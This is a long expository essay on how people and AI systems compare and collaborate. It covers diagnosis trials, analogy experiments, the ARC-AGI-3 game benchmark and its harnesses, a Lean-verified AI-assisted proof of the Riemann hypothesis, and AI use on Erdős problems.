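These results could mean that doctors should leave diagnosis to AI. In 2023, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it. The AI alone also had the highest score in the later trial, and MAI-DxO scored far higher than generalists working without AI. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, where radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI. As with the claims handler and her improved AI, doctors who keep overruling an AI that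 diagnoses better than they do will, on average, make the result worse.

The other explanation is that the doctors' way of working with the AI was poorly designed. The later trial supports this, because most of the gap between doctors and the AI alone closed when that arrangement changed. However, a doctor who copied the AI's answers in that trial would have scored at least as well as the average doctor who worked with it. Better design seems to have stopped doctors from wasting the AI's ability, but there is no sign yet that it let them contribute much of their own.

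The doctors had little opportunity to contribute, however, because in both trials of diagnosis they had the same page of text as the AI and knew nothing else about the patient. In a clinic, a doctor may notice that a man winces when he sits down, or that his wife answers every question for him. That could give doctors the kind of advantage the claims handler had when she had spoken to the customer. A trial that starts with a finished write-up can't measure how large that advantage is.

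Once the facts of a case are written down, the evidence favors letting the AI diagnose first and overruling it only for a specific reason, such as a fact missing from the write-up. The evidence for removing doctors from the rest of the work is much weaker, including examining patients, finding out what patients have left out and deciding with them what to do. A hospital may also need a doctor to take legal responsibility, regardless of who is more accurate.

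The case for better design is stronger for members of the public. Their chatbots had the relevant knowledge, but it often didn't reach the final answer, so a system that asked for missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation could have helped a lot. MAI-DxO's questioning might draw out missing symptoms, but a patient would still have to understand the result and act on it. A better conversation also wouldn't have prevented every error, since the models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time.

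Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Сизов reports that patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This should show whether the system can get the information it needs from a sick person in an emergency department. But the doctors and the AI will assess each patient separately, so the trial, like the *Science* study, won't test them working as a team.

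## Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to people and AI

Turning a patient's complaints into medical terms is a form of translation, and researchers can study this kind of translation more directly with puzzles. They can set a problem that resembles something the solver already knows and see whether the solver notices the resemblance. Psychologists did this with people decades before language models existed.

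### The fortress and the tumor

In the "radiation problem", devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor must use rays to destroy a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove, without destroying the healthy tissue around it. Strong rays would destroy both the tumor and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. Gick and Holyoak (1980) used the problem in *Analogical Problem Solving* to test whether people can apply a solution from a very different subject.

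Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads leading to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads, timed to arrive together. The doctor can do the same by aiming many weak rays at the tumor from different directions. The rays pass harmlessly through healthy tissue, but are strong enough together to destroy the tumor where they meet.

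About 10% of people solved the radiation problem unaided, and 30% solved it after reading the story. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, 75% to 92% solved it. These figures come from the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, which combines the 1980 experiments with later ones from 1983. The chapter divides solving a problem by analogy into noticing that two problems are alike, matching their parts (fortress to tumor, army to rays) and using the match to build a solution. The hint helped only with noticing, and most people could do the rest, so their main difficulty was noticing that the story was relevant.

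Noticing the similarity is probably even harder outside the laboratory. The participants had just read the one story they needed, while a real doctor would have to pick it out from everything she has ever read or heard. But a helper who notices the similarity can explain it to her in a sentence. A language model has been trained on far more stories than any doctor has read, so it could be a very good helper if it can recognize which ones are relevant.

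### Letter strings in a rearranged alphabet

Holyoak later joined a dispute about how well language models handle analogies. In 2023 he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did well on letter puzzles. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? The usual answer is ijkm, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

GPT-3 might have done well only because its training text contained the ordinary alphabet so often. To test this, *Response* (2023), by Hodel and West, used a reordered alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j. In this alphabet, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t should become b f z n. The rule is the same as before, but the solver has to look up which letter comes next. In some puzzles the letters also moved two places instead of one.

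In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave puzzles with altered alphabets to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People remained accurate, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. This looked like evidence that people had learned a general rule and the models had learned something about the ordinary alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation. A rearranged alphabet makes the solver count positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting, but without code it did as badly as the critics had found.

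The reply makes a good case that GPT-4 had recognized the analogy. Code that counts letters doesn't reveal which rule changed the first string, so GPT-4 had to work out the rule itself. But Lewis and Mitchell were right that the models were less reliable than people on unfamiliar versions of a simple task. Someone relying on GPT-4 without code would still have got wrong answers, whatever caused them. These models are several generations old, and researchers have since tested newer ones on much harder puzzles.

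### Games without instructions

The best known of these puzzles are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best models now score 98.5% on the original version and 95.8% on a harder set from 2025, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

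The puzzles may have become familiar to the models, however. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a color. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, examined the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model used the correct colors even though nobody had told it which number stood for which color. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation considers this strong evidence that the model's training data included many ARC puzzles. It also believes that developers can train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they intend to target the test.

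ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the objective. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but they assume basic knowledge, such as that objects persist when they move and that some things bounce.

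In an imaginary game of this kind, a player might discover that one key moves a small square, that the square can't enter gray cells, and that a bar at the edge gets shorter with each move. Once the player sees this as a maze with limited fuel, they can use ordinary ways of solving mazes. The player has to make this translation without being told that the game resembles anything. Each real game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

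The designers tried to prevent players from winning by luck or by reusing a solution to another game. They rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score compares the number of actions the AI takes (a) with a human baseline (h):

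level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores only 25% for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An AI finishes the first two levels in 20 actions each and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 23%, despite finishing four of the six levels. Time spent thinking doesn't affect the score.

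### What a score of 100% means

The human testers were members of the public who came to a center in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat. The foundation gave each game to about ten people and kept it only if at least two of them beat it.

When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two people beat each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. All ten testers who tried one game beat it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across the public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the unpublished games are harder.

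The baseline for each level is the median result among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. An AI that scores 100% is therefore well ahead of the average tester. The Decoder's *ARC AGI 3 offers 2m to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the launch results used different scales for people and AI. The 100% for people was the share of games that someone could beat, while the AI scores measured efficiency.

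### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Even allowing for this, AI did very badly at first. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.2%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models, which also scored below 1%. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model identified what an action did but not how the game worked.

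In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found part of the explanation in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept its recent moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness discarded the oldest moves too.

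When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but the change was reasonable because human testers could remember why they had made their last move.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses the foundation now uses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and summarizes long conversations. The table gives results on the 55 unpublished games the foundation uses to test companies' models. The results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its *Results* page and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

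| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. But the best score without the adapter rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, so better harnesses can't explain all the progress. GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

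Memory seems to have helped more than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness with the maximum effort.

### Failing to see the likeness and failing to use it

A solver can get a puzzle wrong by missing the likeness or by seeing it and failing to carry out the solution. Researchers can often tell which happened by helping with one of these steps and checking whether the result changes. Such tests found opposite weaknesses in people and GPT-4, at least on these tasks. Most people could solve Gick and Holyoak's problem once a hint helped them notice the likeness, and GPT-4 could solve the letter puzzles once code helped it count.

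OpenAI's change to the harness fits the same pattern. The change gave GPT-5.6 Sol no information about the games, so the model must have worked out useful things about them in the official harness but failed to retain them.

In another test, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from Duke University, let Claude Opus 4.6 run code to search the record of its moves. This raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but the model scored 0% on the game BP35 with or without the harness. BP35 was also hard for people. Only two of 14 testers beat it, compared with six of 12 for TR87.

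On BP35, the model may have misunderstood the game, or it may have understood it but been unable to plan the moves. An experimenter could tell a model the rules, the equivalent of Gick and Holyoak's hint, and see whether it then won. In another approach, the foundation estimates the fewest actions anyone needs to finish a level once they know the rules, and compares this with the best first attempts. The difference is roughly the number of actions spent discovering the rules. The official score combines these with the actions spent playing.

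### When a harness does the translating

If people build software that helps a model win, they may have done some of the translation themselves, depending on what they put into it. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded, which means people did all the work. Preserving a model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no ideas about any game.

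*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema that falls between these. The model has to write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% with the official harness. The 95% is somewhat generous, because Sol replayed any game on which it scored below 80%, using more reasoning, and kept the better score. Human testers had only one attempt.

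Zeng and colleagues did part of the translation. They decided, once for all the games, that an unexplained game is the kind of problem a physicist faces when inferring a law from observations, and that the model should treat it that way. This gave the model a general method, but in each game it still had to decide which patches of color were objects and what rules they followed.

Newer models need less of this help. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. This is close to what Schema had required models to do. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would become part of the models, as had already happened with prompting a model to reason step by step.

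The foundation defends its Standard harness by arguing that a specialized harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. This is a good reason to exclude harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, and the Duke results show that these strategies can work on one game and fail on another. It is a weaker reason to discard a model's own reasoning. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, but the adapter's scores are better evidence of what a model can do when users let it keep its reasoning.

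### Whether people still need fewer examples

The best AI models now learn unpublished games in about as few actions as people who complete them. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* claimed that AI's ability to reason depends on what it has learned about a subject and that people's ability doesn't. This is a strong version of the common view that people can generalize from a few examples, while AI needs to have seen many similar cases. The launch scores supported the claim, but the latest scores count heavily against it, at least for games like these.

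A weaker version of this claim may still be true. The private games differ from the public ones, but a company could have trained its model on thousands of other games that come without instructions, which would make this kind of game familiar even if each example was new. The scores don't show whether this happened. Some models also do well on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle and badly on another. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the 2025 grid puzzles but only 2.55% on the games. A harness with better memory might have raised the games score, but the gap is very large.

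Adult players also bring decades of experience with moving objects, and probably some with screens and games. Even so, the testers failed more often than they succeeded on the public games. In the radiation experiments, people who had just read the one example they needed usually failed to use it until someone told them to. Claims about how well people generalize tend to describe people who have already noticed what is relevant.

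People did learn the games much more cheaply. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The testers played about nine games per session, so the foundation paid them less than $20 per game, even when they won. AI may soon become cheaper too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly available model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition. The model tested its guesses with short series of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out.

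The foundation tested people and models separately, so its results can't show augmentation or synergy. If people and models played together, a person would probably add little by choosing between moves, as with today's chess engines. But the person might help a stuck model by suggesting what kind of game it is, much as the hint helped in the radiation experiments.

The games also test only part of framing. Players have to discover the objective, but the designers have already chosen it, and the game confirms a correct guess by moving on to the next level. According to Faisal, the benchmark's organizers see the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration, in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematicians had also set that goal in advance. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early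 2027.

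## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis states that every point where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lies on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. If so, the count of primes up to any number stays about as close to its expected value as possible. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for one million.

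Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The designers of the ARC games knew how to win them, but before this proof, nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis or whether it was true.

### A failed attempt in August

Claude had already tried once with much less help. In early August, a software engineer named Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased version to prove the hypothesis. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". One copy of Claude planned the work and gave instructions to others. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one of these agents, which worked for about three and a half hours overnight. It was told to develop a particular idea for limiting the zeros that lie off the line. The idea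 didn't work, but the agent used the same mathematical object to reach a different result, by a method its instructions hadn't suggested.

The attempt made no progress on the hypothesis itself but led to a significant advance on a related problem, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked it. The paper, Claude (2026), names the AI as its only author and states that the two mathematicians "take responsibility for its communication".

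Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the result in a more intuitive way and extended it. In Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, he compares Claude's approach to using big machines to pull treasure out of an archaeological site. People usually dig carefully, he says, because they want to understand how the treasure came to be there.

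### Two ideas from an easier problem

Alpöge chose a problem that most leading specialists spent little time on because they saw no clear way to attack it, according to 听雨 (2026), in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁*. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Alpöge had been preparing since his student days, when he tried to learn every tool he might one day recognize in the problem.

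听雨 describes how Alpöge usually works, drawing on a profile in Scientific American. He picks a direction and has a group of Claude agents explore it. He shows promising results to outside experts he trusts, and their comments help him decide what the agents should explore next. The output can run to thousands of pages that even specialists can't read, so he has another model restate it in terms they can discuss.

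Alpöge started from an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis, about curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements), which mathematicians had proved long ago. One proof, by the Soviet mathematician Stepanov, limits how many points such a curve can have. It builds a polynomial that equals zero at every point with high multiplicity, which means that each zero counts several times. For instance, (x − 3)² has a zero at 3 that counts twice. In simplified form, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points. For a given degree, higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

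Alpöge posted a four-page note with the proof. Its timeline begins on October 6 with a determinant (a number computed from a square table of numbers) in the style of Stepanov. Mowshowitz traces this to an announcement OpenAI made that day. Alpöge writes that he immediately recognized an argument in OpenAI's work as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

Alpöge then saw that he could combine two quite different ideas, one of them new, in the easier setting, and guided Claude toward a setting where the same combination might work for whole numbers. The obstacle was multiplicity. Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative both equal zero at 3. But a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so they needed a substitute.

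They also had to decide exactly what to bound, and on October 20 they settled on a sum over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) writes it as:

G(X) = Σ Λ(n)(X/n − 1) − X log X + (1 + γ)X

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to X. Λ(n) is the natural logarithm of p if n is a prime p or a power of p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. At X = 10, G is 1.86. At X = 1,000,000, the separate terms run into the millions but almost cancel, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that G stays within about 46 of 1.84. This bound grows in proportion to √X. A zero off the line would eventually push G far outside the bound.

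### How long to make the chain

The substitute for multiplicity came from theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Lifts can be chained, each applied to the result of the last, and each lift plays roughly the same role as one more repeat of a zero in Stepanov's method.

Claude suggested that the proof needed a chain of about √X lifts for primes up to X. That means about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million, and a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he also asked what else the length could have been.

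*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026), a later paper that extends the method, summarizes how the chain leads to a proof. The mathematicians form one determinant from the lifts and bound it from above and below. The largest terms in the two bounds agree, and the remaining terms limit how far a sum over primes can go in one direction. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sum past that limit, so no such zero exists. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none on the left either.

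Alpöge writes that once they had achieved a multiplicity of two, he knew they were going to succeed. But he was out of his element, because he knew little about the functions involved in longer chains. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Unlike most people in Gick and Holyoak's fortress experiment, Alpöge noticed the likeness without a hint, but making it work took an AI with a better command of the technical mathematics.

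Claude compiled the timeline after searching for the relevant material. 听雨 reproduces all 20 entries, which are unevenly spread:

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 4 | The determinant in the style of Stepanov |
| October 8–9 | 2 | A divisibility property of certain curves |
| October 14 | 2 | Determinants that include the quantities the proof needs |
| October 19–20 | 3 | The switch to the sum G |
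| November 15 | 8 | The chain of theta lifts and its length |
| November 16 | 1 | The generalized Riemann hypothesis |

According to one November 15 entry, the "cost" of each lift seemed likely to stop the argument at 2/3, apparently meaning that it would rule out zeros only to the right of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The entry then lists ways around this. The final entry extends the proof to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

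The timeline is a poor guide to who did what. It rarely attributes an idea to either Alpöge or Claude, and it has no entries dated between October 20 and November 15. Alpöge also warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense.

### What the computer checked

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, with no paper. At his request, Claude had also written the argument out in prose, starting with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge said this version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later said the page count was a joke.

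Few people would have taken the note seriously without the Lean code. One specialist told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the code was the only reason to do so. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong.

Lean contains a small program, the kernel, that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. But a person writing in Lean can leave a gap by typing "sorry", or add an unproved assumption. Volunteers therefore searched the files for such gaps and listed every assumption behind the final theorems. They found only Lean's three standard axioms.

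Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same output.
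- Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two separate tools compared the statements and found them identical.
- Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Several checkers written by different people, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

The volunteers ran the last of these checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, in case the original files contained something malicious. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks with help from Claude (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). An independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the final theorems depend on. Using Claude to run the checks doesn't make them circular, because the kernels are ordinary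 programs that produce the same result no matter who runs them. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version that proves exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after five hours. Most of the original's length evidently came from how Claude and Alpöge had written the argument.

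### What people had to check

According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the formal statement that a person still has to compare with the intended theorem is only twenty-odd lines long. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis excludes these trivial zeros. A formal statement that didn't exclude them would be false. If it excluded too much, it might be true and easy to prove, and the kernels would still accept the proof.

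This risk was small for the original hypothesis because its statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. People other than Alpöge and Claude had written and examined it before the proof existed. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were part of the release, so readers had to examine them from scratch. Artificial Wasteland shows that in two of them, a single strict inequality excludes actual zeros that would otherwise make the statement false.

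People therefore had to read only a few lines instead of the whole argument. This was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on what the hypothesis meant and spent years building the library. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that medicine, business and other fields have nothing comparable. The siblings arranging their mother's care, for example, have no twenty-line definition of a good arrangement.

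### A proof that nobody can yet explain

Two days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians are now working on this, partly with AI. Rubinstein used three companies' AI tools to write a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide reduces the main inequality to 13 simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a shorter route to the hypothesis but leaves the central estimate unproved. Readers of these two works can see how the last part of the argument works but still have to trust Lean for the hardest part.

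Other researchers could use the method before anyone had fully explained it. Nine days after the release, Axiom Math extended it to a wider family of zeta functions, also using a chain of theta lifts. This is evidence against what Marcus said two days after the release, which was that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts.

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford University, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. A proof used to exist only if its author understood it. That is no longer true, and Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown this one away. Withholding it would also have prevented others from shortening and studying it, which they began doing within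 days.

Understanding also affects who deserves credit. Quanta Magazine quotes David Holmes as saying that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for errors and answering questions about the work. For this proof, Alpöge and Claude both had ideas, Alpöge takes responsibility, and neither he nor anyone else can yet answer every question. Holmes coauthored the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed. It says that credit belongs to people, whereas Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of some papers.

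### How much Alpöge's guidance mattered

Marcus argues that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. He writes that Alpöge drove a collaboration over months rather than typing "Solve Riemann" and waiting for an answer. Quanta Magazine likewise says that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the magazine contrasted the result with 377 that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

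The August attempt supports Marcus. Claude worked on the same problem with almost no mathematical guidance and failed, then succeeded with Alpöge three months later. People working without AI had failed since 1859. If we treat these failures as the results for Claude alone and people alone, the team did better than both, which is synergy. But the comparison isn't fair to Claude, because Alpöge may have had a better version of it and more computing power, and he started with ideas that OpenAI published only in October. One failure also doesn't show that Claude couldn't solve the problem alone.

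There are good reasons to think Alpöge's guidance mattered less than Marcus believes. Alpöge says that Claude was ahead of him in turning a promising analogy into a proof, and that he lacked the expertise to direct that part closely. One of his starting points came from OpenAI's work. The August agent had shown that Claude could abandon an unpromising idea and find a better one without a person telling it to. AI systems have since solved other famous problems with less human help, so a newer version of Claude might have found this route too. Persiflage guesses that Alpöge succeeded partly through skill with AI and partly through access to better models and more computing power.

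Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. The comparison overlooks the search. Most books in such a library would be worthless, so knowing where to look is a large part of the work, and Alpöge says he chose where to look.

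That account is the main evidence for both sides, and Alpöge is not neutral. He benefits from emphasizing his own guidance, and praise for Claude benefits Anthropic, which had gone public the day before the release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked Alpöge to wait until after the listing, according to 听雨. Alpöge also thanks 17 people by name without explaining what each did, so some of the human contribution may not be his.

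A full record of the conversations from October and November, like the transcript Anthropic published for August, would help most. It could show who first proposed each idea, how many of Alpöge's suggestions led nowhere, and whether Claude would have given up on the successful route if he hadn't insisted on it, but not what Claude would have done without him.

To find that out, Anthropic could rerun the same version of Claude without access to anything published since the proof. Newer models wouldn't be suitable because they may have learned the proof in training. Some runs would start with only the hypothesis, some with the two ideas from the easier problem, and others with the setting where Alpöge thought those ideas might work for whole numbers. If Claude often succeeded with only the hypothesis, Alpöge's guidance saved time but wasn't necessary. If it succeeded only with the ideas or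 the setting, he supplied something it lacked, like the experimenters' hint in the radiation problem. Giving the same model and computing budget to other number theorists would show whether the work needed Alpöge in particular or just someone who knew the field.

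## Other open problems in mathematics, with more and less human help

Most of what we know about Alpöge's share of the Riemann proof comes from Alpöge himself. There is a broader record of AI use on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track the problems, and by mid-2026 a community wiki listed more than 500 uses of AI on them.

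### Who did what on the Erdős problems

Bloom did much of the framing by working out the most sensible version of each problem that Erdős had stated ambiguously, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Some of the problems are much easier than others, and most are in number theory or the mathematics of counting and networks, where language models do better than in other areas.

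The wiki classes attempts at new results by whether a person's involvement was "significant" and whether a comparable result already existed. It has separate categories for supporting work, such as searching the literature. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, counted the entries up to June 30, 2026, the date of the wiki's last data:

| Category | Problems | Records | What it covers |
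|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | No significant human involvement, no comparable earlier result found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | No significant human involvement, comparable result found afterward |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | No significant human involvement, comparable result known beforehand |
| Human-AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Significant human involvement, with or without earlier results |
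| Literature search | 77 | 84 | Using AI to look for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 | Putting a proof or result into a language such as Lean |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | Help with wording or explanation |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | Help with calculations |

The "Problems" column counts each Erdős problem once per category, and the "Records" column counts every entry. If two teams each collaborated with AI on the same problem, the table would show one problem and two records. A problem can appear in several categories, for example once for its proof and again for the Lean version, so adding the "Problems" column would count some problems more than once.

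The first four categories contain 256 records. People had a significant part in 132 of them (52%), and AI worked without significant human involvement in the other 124 (48%). Only 61 records (24%) describe AI working alone on something for which nobody has found a comparable earlier result. These percentages are shares of what people chose to list, not success rates. The wiki mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and it leaves out failed attempts that nobody reported.

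An entry can also change category when someone finds earlier work. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve Problem 333. They believed it was the first time an AI system had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

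In January, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. They contributed a lot of effort but apparently few mathematical ideas. The model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make a problem sound easier than it was. Price has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proposed solution, and repeats this until one seems to work. Barreto then used another AI tool, Aristotle, to check the logic formally. Someone reading only the finished proof wouldn't know any of this. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, warns that the prompts behind such results often remain unpublished, so human insight may have steered the search to an unknown degree.

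Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, and he relies on experts whom Barreto helps him find. This worked well for Problem 1196, on which he and Barreto became coauthors with the mathematician Terence Tao and others. But Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system wrote and checked and that no person has read. The people who post them leave others to find out whether the results are worth anything.

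Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, does more of the work himself. He says the ideas in many of his recent papers came from AI, but he tries to understand, simplify and generalize them, and his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's.

### How often AI succeeds without help

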